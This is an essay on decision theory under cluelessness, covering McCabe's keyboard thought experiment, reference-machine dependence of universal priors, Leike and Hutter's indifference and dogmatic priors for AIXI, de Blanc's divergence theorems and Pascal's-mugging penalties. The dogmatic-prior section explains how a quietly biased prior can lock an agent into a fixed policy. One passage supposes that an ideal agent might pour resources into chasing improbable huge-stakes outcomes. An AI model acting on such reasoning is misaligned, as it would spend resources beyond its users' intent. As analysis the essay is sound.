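Some of Greaves's readers on the Effective Altruism Forum made this objection to her example. Someone who sees you help the old lady may come to think of kindness as more normal and be kinder to others, who may be kinder in turn. It is clearly less plausible that people would see you being kind and conclude that unkindness is normal. But spreading kindness could also do harm. People may give more to charities that save lives, the population may grow, and a larger population might increase the risk of some global catastrophe. Each step is doubtful, but its reverse is not equally doubtful.

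Defenders of simple cluelessness looked for a cleaner example, in which nothing favors either act. One was the choice between helping the old lady on Monday and helping her on Tuesday. The objector replied that people use social media more on Tuesdays, so a good deed done then is slightly more likely to reach a wide audience. Another was the choice of which day to try to conceive a child. A commenter pointed out that an egg survives for only about 12 to 24 hours, so a day's delay may decide whether there is a child at all. It seems that whenever we know enough about two acts to tell them apart, we know something that could give one of them an advantage.

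Yim (2019) also argues, in *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases fails. Complex cases are those with real reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. In Yim's version of the story, old ladies may tell their grandchildren about kind strangers. Grandchildren who hear such stories may grow up more charitable, and Greaves herself counts what they do with their money as a complex case.

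Greaves gives a partial answer in a footnote, where she extends "foreseeable" to any effect that we have clear overall reason to think likelier on one act than on the other, however improbable it is on both. If we have clear overall reason to think that helping spreads kindness, then the spread of kindness is foreseeable, and her claim is only about unforeseeable effects. We can split the expected-utility difference into a part from exact counterparts, which is zero as she says, and a part from everything else.

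This rescues the principle, but not the conclusion McCabe wanted from it. The slight reasons are now in the part that doesn't cancel, and they may outweigh the act's immediate effects. Suppose helping the old lady raises the chance of a lasting benefit to a trillion future people by one in a hundred billion. That adds ten people to the expected number who benefit, compared with the one old lady. The objector on the forum didn't recommend thinking about such stories, since anyone who tried to weigh all of them before every decision would never act. That is sensible advice about how to spend one's time, but the objector still concedes that the sum would probably not be zero if somebody worked it out.

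Exact symmetry between acts therefore seems to be rare outside artificial examples, and McCabe's keystrokes are no exception. QWERTYUIOP is the top row of letters on a keyboard, so a programmer might well choose it as a test phrase or hidden trigger. That makes a simulation more likely to respond to those letters than to no typing at all. This seems to raise the chances of both rescue and slaughter, and McCabe could still claim that it raises them equally. But there are slight reasons to think otherwise. Switching off a simulation is easier than rescuing the people in it, which counts against typing. On the other hand, programmers build more emergency stops than doomsday buttons. Both considerations are weak, but it would be surprising if they balanced exactly.

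### Evidence from having the thought

The mention of QWERTYUIOP made McCabe's position harder to defend. One participant in the 2007 thread suggested that the operator of the simulation may have planted the thought. If that is possible, merely considering a hypothesis could make it more or less likely than the opposite hypothesis.

Let T be the event that it occurs to McCabe that typing the letters might kill N people. By Bayes' theorem, T raises the probability that typing kills people, relative to the probability that it saves them, only if T is more likely in a world where typing kills than in one where it saves. But an obvious explanation of T is that he wanted an example of a pointless act and had a keyboard in front of him, and this explanation works equally well in both worlds.

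A tiny chance of interference is enough to spoil the equality, however. Suppose that the thought would occur to him by itself with a probability of one in a thousand in either world. In the world where typing kills, suppose there is an additional chance of one in a trillion that the operator plants it as a warning. The thought is then more likely in that world by a factor of 1 + 10^−9. In the earlier example, with 10^50 lives at stake and a probability of 10^−40 for each hypothesis, this changes the expected difference by about

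10^50 × 10^−40 × 10^−9 = 10

lives, against typing.

But an operator might also plant false warnings to discourage people from typing letters that would save lives. If a false warning is twice as likely as an honest one, the same thought becomes a reason to type. So the thought may well be evidence, but McCabe can't say what it is evidence for until he has a view about the motives of simulation operators, which he hasn't observed either. An agent that goes through all the hypotheses in a fixed order wouldn't have even this evidence, because it would reach the hypothesis that typing QWERTYUIOP kills people whether or not that hypothesis is true.

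## Does a prior that favours simple hypotheses produce a difference?

An agent with no data still needs a prior, and the best-known method for choosing one makes simple hypotheses more probable than complicated ones. Ray Solomonoff made this method exact in 1964 by measuring simplicity as the length of a computer program. The commenter who sided with McCabe relied on the same idea when he wrote that a hypothesis and its reversal have the same complexity. Measured in program length, the two complexities are always close but need not be equal. If enough lives are at stake, a difference of one bit can decide what the agent should do.

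### Programs, lengths and weights

A computer can read a string of 0s and 1s as its program and print another string. Some of these computers are *universal*, meaning they can imitate any other after reading a suitable opening string. Solomonoff thought of that opening string as "translation instructions" (Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen, 2025, *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?*). The agent's designer picks one universal computer as the *reference machine* and measures every hypothesis by the programs that express it on that machine.

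Suppose we choose a program by flipping a coin for each bit. A given three-bit program comes up with probability 1/8, and a given program of n bits comes up with probability 2^−n, which is called its weight. No program may be the beginning of another, which keeps the weights from adding up to more than 1. Several programs can express the same hypothesis, so its prior probability is the sum of their weights. The length of the shortest of these programs is the hypothesis's *Kolmogorov complexity*.

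To use this for a decision, we can let each program take the agent's act as a further input and print a description of what happens next, including to people the agent will never observe. The result is a *universal prior*, which gives some weight to every hypothesis that a computer can express. Long hypotheses get little weight, but a hypothesis about a great many people can be short, because a number as large as 2^400 takes only five characters to write.

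The recipe gives sensible predictions. In an example from *Realism about the external world* (2026), a predictor that receives only 1s assigns an ever higher probability to the next symbol being a 1.

No agent can calculate this prior exactly, because doing so would mean running an unlimited number of programs for an unlimited time (Young 2026, *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*). An agent with this prior would have to approximate the differential, perhaps by ignoring programs that run for too long, and could not "just compute" it, as Yudkowsky suggested. The approximation could itself create a difference if the program for one hypothesis finishes just before the cutoff and the program for its mirror image finishes just after.

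### What a mirror image costs

Let h be the hypothesis that typing saves N people and h′ the hypothesis that typing kills them, with everything else the same. Any program for h becomes a program for h′ if we put an instruction in front of it to run the program and then exchange "saved" and "killed" wherever the output describes the remote people. Every universal machine has such an instruction, because it can simulate a computer that runs programs normally and then makes the exchange. The instruction's length, c bits, depends on the reference machine but not on h.

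Each program for h of length n therefore has a counterpart for h′ of length n + c, with a weight 2^c times smaller. Adding up all the programs gives P(h′) ≥ 2^−c × P(h). Exchanging the words twice restores the original story, so the same argument works in the other direction, and

2^−c ≤ P(h′) / P(h) ≤ 2^c.

Universality guarantees only this bound. If c is 10, one hypothesis might be 1,024 times as probable as its mirror image. The same reasoning applies to exchanging the acts, though the instruction to exchange them may have a different length.

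A designer can make c smaller. Bauwens and colleagues describe how to build a chosen operation into a machine so that a program needs only one bit to call it. Programs that begin with 1 run as they did before, and programs that begin with 0 apply the operation to the output of whatever follows. If the operation exchanges "saved" and "killed", then c is 1, and neither hypothesis can be more than twice as probable as the other. Suppose the old machine favored h over h′ by 1,000 to 1. The new one favors it by almost exactly 2 to 1, which is much closer to the ratio of 1 that McCabe needs but still falls short of it.

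### One bit and 2^400 lives

Here is an invented example. Suppose that 2^400 people are at stake, that leaving the keyboard alone has no effect on them, and that only two hypotheses matter. The hypothesis that typing saves them has one program, which is 300 bits long. The hypothesis that typing kills them also has one program, which is 301 bits long. The expected-utility difference is

2^400 × 2^−300 − 2^400 × 2^−301 = 2^100 − 2^99 = 2^99,

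or about 6 × 10^29 lives in favor of typing. With 2^300 people at stake and programs of the same lengths, the difference would be half a life. The large stakes matter because a program can describe a larger population without becoming much longer, and this prior has no separate penalty for the number of people in one agent's power.

A different choice of machine reverses this result. Another computer, V, runs every program exactly as the first machine, U, does, except that it swaps "saved" and "killed" in the part of the output about the remote people. V is also universal. The opening string that makes V imitate a computer T is the one that makes U imitate T with the words swapped, because the two swaps cancel. On V, the 300-bit program outputs a description in which typing kills the 2^400 people, and the 301-bit program outputs one in which typing saves them. The difference is now 2^99 lives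 against typing.

The reversal also holds with more than two hypotheses. V exchanges the fates in every program at once, so whatever U implies about the remote people, V implies the opposite by the same amount, as long as the sum converges. U and V can each be described as the other with an extra step, so the extra step is no reason to dismiss V as contrived.

A universal prior will therefore produce the nonzero differential that McCabe asked about, unless the machine treats mirror hypotheses alike, by chance or by design. Yudkowsky was right to question the word "exactly". But the sign of the differential comes from the designer's choice of programming language, which has no connection with the people at stake.

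Some comparisons of complexity are less arbitrary than this. If translating programs from either machine to the other takes at most d bits, then switching machines changes a hypothesis's complexity by at most d bits. So a hypothesis that is more than 2d bits simpler than another on one machine is simpler on both. *Realism about the external world* describes the usual practice in the field as proving only theorems that hold for every universal machine. The sign of the expected-utility difference can change with the machine, because mirror hypotheses are never more than c bits apart.

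The translations between real programming languages are much longer than one bit. Bauwens and colleagues report that Kolmogorov expected complexities measured in different reasonable languages to differ by hundreds of bits. Leonid Levin, who proposed a specific language in 1977, thought that a difference of several tens of bits might be achievable, but that reducing it to a few bits would require a very explicit idea of what makes a measure of complexity natural. Bauwens and colleagues make a rough guess of 10,000 to 100,000 bits, based on the size of interpreters for early home computers.

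A rescue requires people to have been in danger first, which takes some extra description, so perhaps its program is usually a little longer than the program for a slaughter. That would be a reason to expect the difference to count against typing on many machines that people would actually build. An argument that this holds for all sensible languages would have to specify which machines are sensible and show that the result holds despite differences between languages that are far larger than the extra description.

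### An agent that finds every act equally good

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove how much the choice of machine can affect decisions. They study AIXI, an idealized agent that Hutter defined in 2000. At each step, AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. It starts from a universal prior over environments that a computer can simulate, and it chooses actions to maximize its expected future rewards, which may be weighted so that later ones count for less.

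Their first theorem assumes that AIXI has a finite lifetime, meaning that it places no value on rewards after some step m. Under this assumption, there is a universal prior, the *indifference prior*, for which every possible way of behaving is optimal.

The proof puts a scrambler in front of an ordinary reference machine. Suppose there are two actions, 0 and 1. The new machine reads the first m bits of a program, one for each of the first m steps. If the bit is 1, the machine flips the agent's action before passing it to the simulated environment. If the bit is 0, it leaves the action unchanged. The rest of the program runs as usual. All strings of m bits have equal weight, so the environment is equally likely to receive a 0 or a 1 at each of these steps, whatever the agent does. The rewards in these steps are therefore independent of the actions, and AIXI has no reason to prefer one action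 to another. A similar scrambler works for any finite number of actions.

With m = 1, this machine gives each hypothesis exactly the same weight as the hypothesis with the two acts exchanged, so the pairing proof applies. Leike and Hutter regard the machine as unnatural. It has no programs of m bits or fewer, and the theorem no longer holds if we give the agent a longer lifetime without changing the machine.

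### An agent that never disobeys

The second theorem doesn't need a finite lifetime. A *policy* is a rule that specifies an action for every possible history. For any policy that a computer can follow and any threshold ε above zero, Leike and Hutter construct a universal prior, the *dogmatic prior*, that makes AIXI follow the policy as long as the policy's expected reward is above ε. Rewards range from 0 to 1, and the expected reward is calculated with an ordinary universal prior.

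The dogmatic prior adds one special environment to the ordinary mixture of environments. As long as the agent follows the policy, this environment behaves as the ordinary mixture predicts. Once the agent first departs from the policy, the environment gives zero reward forever. The dogmatic prior gives this environment a weight of 1/2 and multiplies the ordinary weights by ε/2.

While the agent obeys, its experience fits both parts equally well, so their relative weights never change. With ε = 0.01, the agent remains about 99% sure that disobedience would end all future reward. Even if disobedience earned the highest possible rewards under the ordinary mixture, it would be worth at most 0.01/1.01, or about 0.0099. Obedience is worth more than 0.01, so the agent obeys and never finds out whether the punishment was real.

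The policy can be worse than random guessing. In one of their examples, AIXI gets a reward for each bit of a sequence that it predicts correctly, and a dogmatic prior makes it keep to a policy that is right a third of the time, when random guessing would be right half the time. AIXI departs from the policy only when it expects almost no further reward from following it.

These theorems show that bad universal priors exist, but not that a designer who chose a machine for ordinary reasons would end up with one. Still, a machine that is dogmatic about a simple policy, such as never touching a keyboard, may be close to an ordinary machine. For ε = 0.01, the dogmatic machine needs at most seven extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs. For the ordinary machine to run the dogmatic machine's programs, the translation has to describe the policy, which takes few bits when the policy is simple.

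### Caring about people instead of rewards

AIXI values only the rewards it receives. If two programs always give it the same observations and rewards in response to the same actions, AIXI treats them as the same environment, whatever else they compute. People might be rescued in one program and massacred in the other. An agent whose utility function includes people it can't observe has to distinguish between the two programs, because what happens to those people may be the only thing that makes typing better or worse than not typing.

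Both of Leike and Hutter's constructions still work for this agent if the programs also print what happens to the remote people. The scrambler makes those people's fate independent of the act, as it did with the rewards. The special environment can kill the people, instead of withholding reward, after any departure from the policy.

A much smaller bias is enough here than in the dogmatic prior, which has to make AIXI almost certain of punishment because AIXI's rewards never exceed 1. In the example with 2^400 lives, hypotheses with prior probabilities of about 2^−300 reverse the decision. The smaller bias is also harder to detect. A designer who inspected the dogmatic machine might notice that half the total weight belongs to a single environment that punishes disobedience, but nobody would notice that one 300-bit program was slightly shorter than its mirror image.

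AIXI could also discover its mistake, because if it disobeyed once and then received a positive reward, it would know that it was not in the special environment. Leike and Hutter point to a variant by Tor Lattimore that explores more, and whose average performance eventually approaches the best possible on any universal machine. They add that this takes a lot of exploration, some of it very dangerous. Exploration would not help an agent that cares about people it cannot observe, because it would never learn whether anyone had died, however many times it typed the letters.

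### What data can correct

People who use universal priors for prediction have a good reason not to worry much about which reference machine they choose. Suppose a computer M gives the right probabilities for a sequence of observations, and the reference machine needs an opening string of k bits to imitate M. Then the universal prior gives any sequence x at least 2^−k times the probability that M gives it. Young states the consequence in terms of *log loss*, a penalty equal to minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that a predictor gave to what happened. The universal prior's total loss is at most k bits more than M's, however long the sequence is.

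If k is 300, the average excess over a million observations is at most 0.0003 bits per observation. Another machine might need 500 bits instead, which would raise this limit to 0.0005. Either limit shrinks as observations accumulate, so a poor choice of language soon makes little difference. For a sequence without any randomness, the number of wrong predictions also has an upper limit, which changes only by a constant when the machine changes.

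Data cannot make up for a poor choice between U and V. These machines differ only in what they print about people the agent never observes, so they give every possible sequence of observations the same probability. Two agents, one starting with each machine, could make the same million observations and identical predictions throughout. In the invented example, their initial estimates of the value of typing would differ by 2^100 lives. If everything they observed was equally likely on both hypotheses, they would still give opposite answers at the end.

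Young extends Solomonoff's method so that the agent also learns which machine to use. The agent begins with weights on all the universal machines and shifts them toward those that predict its data best. It might come to favor a machine in whose language rescues are harder to describe than killings, simply because that machine predicts its data well. That could reverse its attitude to typing. But it could never learn to prefer either U or V to the other, so their relative weights would stay as the designer set them.

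### The search for a natural machine

If one reference machine were clearly correct, the agent would have a reason to accept the sign it gives. Leike and Hutter consider requiring the machine to be easy to translate to and from some standard machine, but object that this only moves the problem to the choice of standard machine. The requirement also couldn't distinguish U from V, since each can run the other's programs with c extra bits.

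Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* tried to choose among universal machines by comparing how easily they imitate one another. It starts with a string of a million random bits, which has a probability of about 2^−1,000,000 on an ordinary machine. Another universal machine can be defined to print the whole string when given the single-bit program 0, which raises the string's probability to more than 1/2. This second machine can imitate the ordinary one with one extra bit, while the ordinary one needs about a million bits to imitate it. This suggests that unnatural machines may be the ones that are hard to imitate.

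Müller imagines a random walk in which each universal machine receives random bits and turns into whatever machine those bits make it imitate. If the walk visited each machine with a stable long-run frequency, we could use the frequencies as weights and average over the machines. He proves that no such frequencies exist. The walk can start along a chain of machines, each of which nearly always imitates a slightly altered copy of itself, and with probability at least 0.28 it never comes back.

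The frequencies do exist for some restricted sets of machines. If such a set also contains, for every machine, a version with certain outputs exchanged, then the exchanged outputs have exactly equal probability. That would help McCabe's case, because turning "saved" into "killed" is such an exchange. But somebody has to choose the set, and Müller shows that renaming the outputs of a workable set always gives another workable set. U and V differ only by such a renaming, and Müller argues that this freedom to rename will defeat any attempt to remove the dependence on the machine.

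Choosing the weights by hand doesn't help either. Young proves that averaging the priors of universal machines gives the prior of some universal machine, and that every such prior is an average of this kind, so averaging gives the designer no new options. In the invented example, the difference is zero only if U and V have equal weights. If we give U a weight of 0.6 and V a weight of 0.4, the difference is still about 10^29 lives in favor of typing.

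Others have tried to say directly what would be natural. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) observes that choosing a machine amounts to choosing a code for describing other machines, and suggests that it is easier to argue for a natural code. Even if so, it is hard to see why a natural code would use 1 for "saved" and 0 for "killed" instead of the reverse. *Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015) proposes the physical universe as the reference machine and measures a message's complexity by the volume of the smallest device that can compute it. Applying this measure requires knowledge of physics, so an agent without data cannot use it. It is also unclear why sizes in our universe should be evidence about the motives of someone outside it. The same work reports that Solomonoff had found an objective machine himself but rejected it because he wanted the choice of machine to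 express what a person already knows.

A different approach is to require symmetry between rewards and punishments. A standard measure of machine intelligence averages an agent's rewards over all environments, using universal weights. *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (2021) extends this measure to environments that can also punish. It shows that on some universal machines, rewards and punishments mirror each other exactly, and an agent that ignores its rewards scores zero. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) calls intrinsically desirable properties of machines "elusive" but offers symmetry as a candidate.

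A symmetric machine for McCabe is easy to build. The first bit of every program determines whether "saved" and "killed" are exchanged, and the rest of the program runs on U. Mirror hypotheses then have equal priors, and no hypothesis has less than half the prior it had on U. This machine seems to me the most reasonable choice for a designer who has no view about what simulation operators want.

The designer still has to decide which symmetries to build in, the same problem that arose with the strings of ten letters. The designer can't build in every possible renaming, because infinitely many outputs would then need the same probability, and any positive number added to itself enough times exceeds 1.

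Nobody had found a natural machine by 2026. Bauwens and colleagues list specific languages by Levin, Gregory Chaitin and John Tromp, and doubt that anyone else ever made essential use of the first two. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) treats the machine as part of an observer's point of view and suggests that people agree on one that reflects their common knowledge. This keeps the constants small for people who share a world, but an agent without data has no common knowledge, and even small constants are too large when 2^400 lives are at stake.

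An agent could avoid the choice by accepting only comparisons that hold on every universal machine. It could not then rank typing against leaving the keyboard alone, because the two acts rank in opposite orders on U and V. It could not call them equally good either. If they were equal, an extra five dollars for typing would make typing better, but the orders on U and V would still be opposite.

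## What happens when the number of people at stake has no upper limit?

The examples so far fixed the number of people at stake, usually at 10^50 or 2^400. A universal prior has no such limit, because it gives some weight to every number of people that a program can describe, and short programs can describe far larger numbers. Without a limit on the stakes, the sum that defines the expected-utility difference may be undefined.

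### Numbers that outgrow their descriptions

The carets in 3^^^^3 stand for repeated operations. One caret is ordinary exponentiation, so 3^3 is 27. Two carets repeat the exponentiation, so 3^^3 is 3^(3^3), or 7,625,597,484,987. Three carets repeat the two-caret operation, so 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents made of about 7.6 trillion 3s. If adding a fourth caret lengthens a program by ten bits, the prior falls by a factor of 1,024, but the number of people grows by a vastly larger factor.

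A simplicity prior can deal with smaller promises. In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky imagines a mugger who promises to save 10^100 lives. A complete description of a being with that power might well take more than 332 bits, which would put its prior below 10^−100 and the expected number of lives saved below one. But if the mugger promises a googolplex of lives, the description would have to be about a googol bits long to keep the expected number below one, and nobody can seriously claim that it is. Yudkowsky thought that Bostrom's version of the story, in which the mugger offers a quintillion (10^18) days of happiness, missed this difficulty, because he was willing to give a stranger's claim to such powers a probability of less than 1 in 10^18.

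If we replace the 2^400 people in the earlier example with 3^^^3, the programs of 300 and 301 bits give a difference of 3^^^3 × 2^−301 lives. No ordinary reason for typing or not typing could outweigh that difference.

The sign can also change, because hypotheses about 3^^^^3 people outweigh all of this. A slight mismatch among them can reverse it, and a mismatch among still larger hypotheses can reverse it again. No matter how many programs the agent has examined, a longer one may reverse the result.

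### Doing without the mugger

This arithmetic does not require a stranger. In the comments on *Pascal's Mugging*, Mitchell remarked that "you can pascal-mug yourself", because anyone can wonder whether something they do determines the fate of 3^^^^3 people. The commenter who sided with McCabe about the keyboard disagreed, but his objection depends on the exact symmetry that was hard to establish.

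Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, continue Bostrom's dialogue and make the same point. Their mugger tells readers to imagine that the next person they speak to is secretly him, making an unspoken offer in exchange for their wallet. Hiller and Hasan contrast this with the St. Petersburg game, a puzzle in which a casino tosses a coin until it lands tails and pays 2^n rubles for n heads. The expected payment is infinite, but a player can refuse because no casino has that much money. Readers can't check whether the imaginary mugger has the means to pay, and his offer is open at every moment of the day.

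An ideal agent with a universal prior already includes every program in its sum, without needing to imagine any of them, and some of those programs make 3^^^^3 lives depend on whether it types. Another commenter in the 2007 thread concluded that such an agent might devote substantial resources to searching for improbable events with enormous consequences.

### De Blanc's theorem

Yudkowsky had discussed a version of the problem with the mathematician Peter de Blanc in 2006. A series *converges* if its running total settles toward a fixed number. In *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, de Blanc (2007) proved that expected utilities do not converge under the following assumptions.

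- The environment is a function that takes a natural number as input and returns another as output. The agent knows the outputs for some finite set of inputs.
- The agent gives a positive probability to every computable function that fits what it knows. These probabilities have a computable floor: a computer can take the number of any program and return a positive fraction, and if the program computes one of these functions, the fraction is no larger than that function's probability.
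- Utility depends only on the output, and its size, ignoring the sign, is at least as great as some computable function that has no upper limit.

For any input that the agent hasn't tried, the expected utility is then a series that does not converge.

The proof uses the fact that some quantities grow too fast for any computer to calculate. If we number all the programs, we can define B(x) as the largest output that any of the first x programs gives for the untried input. No computer can calculate B, because some programs never finish and there is no general way to tell which. B also exceeds every computable function infinitely often.

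De Blanc turns each program that finishes into a hypothesis that fits the agent's data and assigns the untried input a utility at least as large in absolute value as the program's output. The computable floor limits how fast the probabilities of these hypotheses can shrink. B exceeds that limit infinitely often, so infinitely many hypotheses have a utility larger in absolute value than 1 divided by their probability. Each contributes a term of at least 1 or at most −1 to the series. The series therefore can't converge, because its terms would have to shrink toward zero.

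A zero-data agent fits the theorem because its set of known inputs is empty. We can let the input be the act and the output a code number for a complete description of what happens, including to people the agent will never observe. If utility is the number of lives saved minus the number taken, it is computable and has no limit. Taking the difference in utility between the two acts doesn't help, because we can build the same hypotheses so that typing has the enormous utility and not typing has a utility of zero. The series for the difference then also has infinitely many terms of size 1 or more.

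De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extended the result to agents that act repeatedly and judge whole policies. If utility has no computable upper limit, the expected utility of every policy is either undefined or infinite, and it is always undefined if utility has no limit in either direction. This version assumes that utility depends only on what the agent perceives. De Blanc considered this perhaps his most questionable assumption, comparing it to caring about your perception of your family instead of your family. His later theorem doesn't cover an agent that cares about unobservable people, though he suspected it could be generalized. The 2007 theorem, as read above, does cover such an agent, because that reading counts the fate of those people as part of the output.

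De Blanc gives an example of an unbounded utility function under which every policy has a finite expected utility. The utility of a sequence of perceptions is its Kolmogorov complexity, which isn't computable and grows too slowly to offset the prior's shrinking probabilities. He therefore didn't show that every agent with unbounded utility is inconsistent, although people sometimes read him that way, according to the LessWrong entry on the mugging.

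### Adding the same terms in another order

A perfectly symmetric prior doesn't solve this problem. Suppose that typing saves 4 people with probability 1/4, 8 people with probability 1/8, 16 people with probability 1/16, and so on, and that it kills 4, 8, 16 and so on with the same probabilities. These probabilities add up to 1. Not typing has no effect. Each outcome in which typing saves 2^k people contributes 2^k × 2^−k = 1 to the expected-utility difference between typing and not typing, and each outcome in which it kills 2^k people contributes −1.

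If we pair each rescue with the slaughter of the same size, the total is zero, as in the pairing proof. But we can also pair the slaughter of 4 with the rescue of 8, the slaughter of 8 with the rescue of 16, and so on. Each pair still adds up to zero, but the rescue of 4 is left over, so the total is 1. If we add two rescues for every slaughter, the running total grows without limit. Each calculation counts every hypothesis exactly once, but in a different order. The expected-utility difference therefore has no value until someone chooses an order, and nothing about typing or the remote people gives a reason to choose one over another.

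An agent can still call typing and not typing equally good if exchanging the two acts leaves the prior unchanged, because they then have the same chance of every outcome. This requires a new principle, since the ordinary rule compares expected utilities and here neither act has one. The chances must also match exactly. Symmetry between saving and killing doesn't guarantee such a match, because in the example typing is a gamble and leaving the keyboard alone is not.

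### Hanson's leverage penalty

The economist Robin Hanson suggested in the 2007 thread that if many people's lives are at stake, what happens to them probably has little to do with what any one random person claims to be able to do. Someone explained in reply that if 3^^^^3 people exist, they can't all have sole control over one another's existence, so the chance that any one of them does must fall in proportion to their number.

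The argument has the following form. Let w be the prior probability of a world with n people, one of whom can decide the fate of all the rest by typing. If the agent is equally likely to be any of the n people, its chance of being that person is 1/n. Let u be the probability that typing then saves the others, and v the probability that it kills them. This world contributes about

n × w × (1/n) × (u − v) = w × (u − v)

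lives to the expected-utility difference. The number of people has canceled out, which leaves only the difference between the chances of helping and harming, weighted by the probability of the world.

In the earlier example with 2^400 people, the programs of 300 and 301 bits gave a difference of 2^99 lives. With the leverage penalty, the difference is 2^−300 − 2^−301, or 2^−301 of a life. Any ordinary reason outweighs this difference, but the difference isn't zero. It becomes zero only if u = v, and the penalty gives no reason to expect u and v to be equal.

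In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky gives a looser limit. He allows up to ten people to share responsibility for an event, and up to ten events to determine a person's fate, so a randomly chosen agent has a chance of at most 100/n of controlling n people. He thinks we would all accept this if we were assigning priors "at the dawn of reasoning", which is the zero-data agent's situation. But the argument relies on the principle of indifference again, this time about which person the agent is.

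Commenters soon found problems with this use. One imagined a mugger who threatens to create 3^^^^^3 suffering pigs. If the agent is sure that it isn't a pig, the penalty depends only on the number of people, while the stakes depend on the number of pigs. Someone replied that the penalty works only if the agent counts the same beings in its ethics as in its estimate of who it might be. That seems right, and it means a designer has to make two seemingly unrelated decisions match.

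Another commenter pointed out that Solomonoff's method doesn't include the penalty. Suppose the mugger adds that all his victims will know they are powerless. You don't know that you are powerless, so if his story is true, you can't be one of the victims, and an ordinary universal prior doesn't lower the story's probability because of how many victims there are. To keep the penalty, the agent has to first treat itself as equally likely to be anyone in the story, and only then take account of what it knows about itself.

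### Why the penalty needs a second one

The leverage penalty limits what each world contributes, but there are infinitely many possible sizes. Yudkowsky imagines an agent that gives a probability of 1/3^^^3 to saving 3^^^3 lives, a probability of 1/(3^^^3 + 1) to saving one more than that, and so on forever. Each possibility is worth one life, so the total is infinite. (The probabilities also add up to more than 1, so the agent couldn't consistently hold them all if the possibilities exclude one another.)

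The mugger could exploit even a single step of this. An agent that gives his promise to save 3^^^3 lives a probability of exactly 1/3^^^3 expects to save one life for five dollars, which is cheap. The agent could then ask him to save only 3^^^3/500 lives for a penny. It would expect to save one life this way too, since the smaller promise is 500 times as probable.

Yudkowsky fixes this by keeping the complexity penalty as well. Each world has a weight w that depends on the length of its programs, and these weights add up to no more than 1. Since u − v lies between −1 and 1, the worlds together contribute at most one life in either direction, or 100 with his looser limit. Their contributions therefore have the same total in any order. The pairing proof works again, so a symmetric prior gives exactly zero, and an uneven one gives a difference within these limits.

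Utility is still unbounded, and the combined prior can still give some weight to every computable hypothesis that involves finitely many people. De Blanc's theorem doesn't apply to this prior because no computable function gives a positive lower bound on its probabilities. The probability of a hypothesis now falls as fast as the number of people in it rises, and that number can grow faster than any computable function.

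Yudkowsky wasn't sure that the two penalties fit together, and wondered whether any possible reality could match them. He speculated that one might, in which all computable universes exist, simpler ones have a larger share of reality, and each universe divides its share among its parts. He also worried about infinite universes, where a share of 1/n makes no sense, and called the whole problem "wide-open".

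### The agent that cannot believe its eyes

*Pascal's Muggle* is named after the main objection to the penalty, which Yudkowsky raised himself. A mugger offers to save a googolplex of lives. When his victim refuses, the mugger tears open the sky and shows himself at a console in another universe. The victim still refuses, because his prior probability that the mugger had such power was about one in a googolplex, and overcoming that would take about a googol bits of evidence. If the victim's eyes supply a million bits a second, he will have only about 3 × 10^15 bits after a century.

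A few days later, a colleague shows him some simple equations that explain all the telescope data on dark energy. The equations imply that our descendants could use dark energy to run a googolplex of minds. Anyone alive today who could prevent this would have enormous leverage, so his prior makes him reject the equations however well they fit the data. It is hard to accept a prior that makes someone reject good physics because of how many people the physics would allow to exist.

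Yudkowsky replies that at ordinary astronomical scales, evidence can easily overcome the penalty. If about 10^11 humans control a future containing 10^80 centuries of life, the penalty makes it improbable that you are one of those humans by a factor of about 10^68, or 226 bits. Looking around the room gives you far more evidence than that, because almost nobody in the distant future would see what you see. You can therefore believe you hold a position of great influence, despite the penalty, so long as your experiences are as rare as the position.

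When 3^^^3 lives are at stake, no experience is rare enough to convince the agent that it can save them, because far more people will hallucinate being in that position than will actually be in it. But Yudkowsky noticed that the agent can behave sensibly without believing that it has this power. Suppose the hole in the sky is a billion times likelier if the mugger is honest. Seeing it raises the probability that he is honest from 1/3^^^3 to about 10^9/3^^^3, so the expected benefit of paying him is a billion lives. The agent hands over the five dollars while remaining almost certain that he is lying. If he promised to save 3^^^^3 lives on the same evidence, the agent would value the offer equally.

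This answers the objection for choices but not for beliefs. Yudkowsky himself found it suspiciously clever. If he saw a hole in the sky, he would rather conclude that he had been wrong to assign such a low prior, and reconsider it. That is sensible for people, who can't work out everything their beliefs imply, but he admits that it departs from Bayes' theorem and that he hasn't fully specified it. An ideal agent that has calculated its prior correctly couldn't respond this way, because it has made no mistake.

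The reply is reassuring about McCabe's keystrokes, because if there is no evidence about whether typing helps or harms the remote people, nothing multiplies the small difference that the penalties leave.

### Changing the utilities instead

The leverage penalty changes the agent's probabilities. Another remedy, which de Blanc thought might be the simplest, is to limit utility. If no outcome is worth more than M lives or less than −M, then hypotheses with a total probability of w change the difference by at most 2M × w. The series always converges, so a symmetric prior gives exactly zero. With an uneven prior, the result depends on M. If M is a trillion lives and the relevant hypotheses have a total probability of 2^−300, the difference is at most about 10^−78 of a life. If M is 2^400, the difference can be as large as in the original example.

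Limiting utility can change how an agent ranks gambles, even if it doesn't change how the agent ranks outcomes. One participant in the 2007 thread argued that we lose nothing by imposing a limit, because we can replace any positive utility f with f/(f + 1), which ranks outcomes in the same order and never exceeds 1. But this replacement reverses the choice between saving one person for certain and taking a 50% chance of saving three. If utility is the number of lives saved, the gamble is better, with 1.5 expected lives saved against 1. After the replacement, saving one person is worth 1/2 and saving three is worth 3/4, so the gamble is worth only 3/8 and the agent should save the one person.

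*Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* summarizes an argument by the economist Robert Aumann that utility has an upper limit. If it had none, then for any probability, however small, some prize would be so good that you should give up a long and happy life for that chance of winning it. Most people would refuse. But Aumann's argument concerns what a person wants for their own life, and the difficulty here concerns other people. It may be reasonable to think that nothing could be a million times better for someone than a long and happy life, but it is harder to believe that a million deaths are less than a million times as bad as one.

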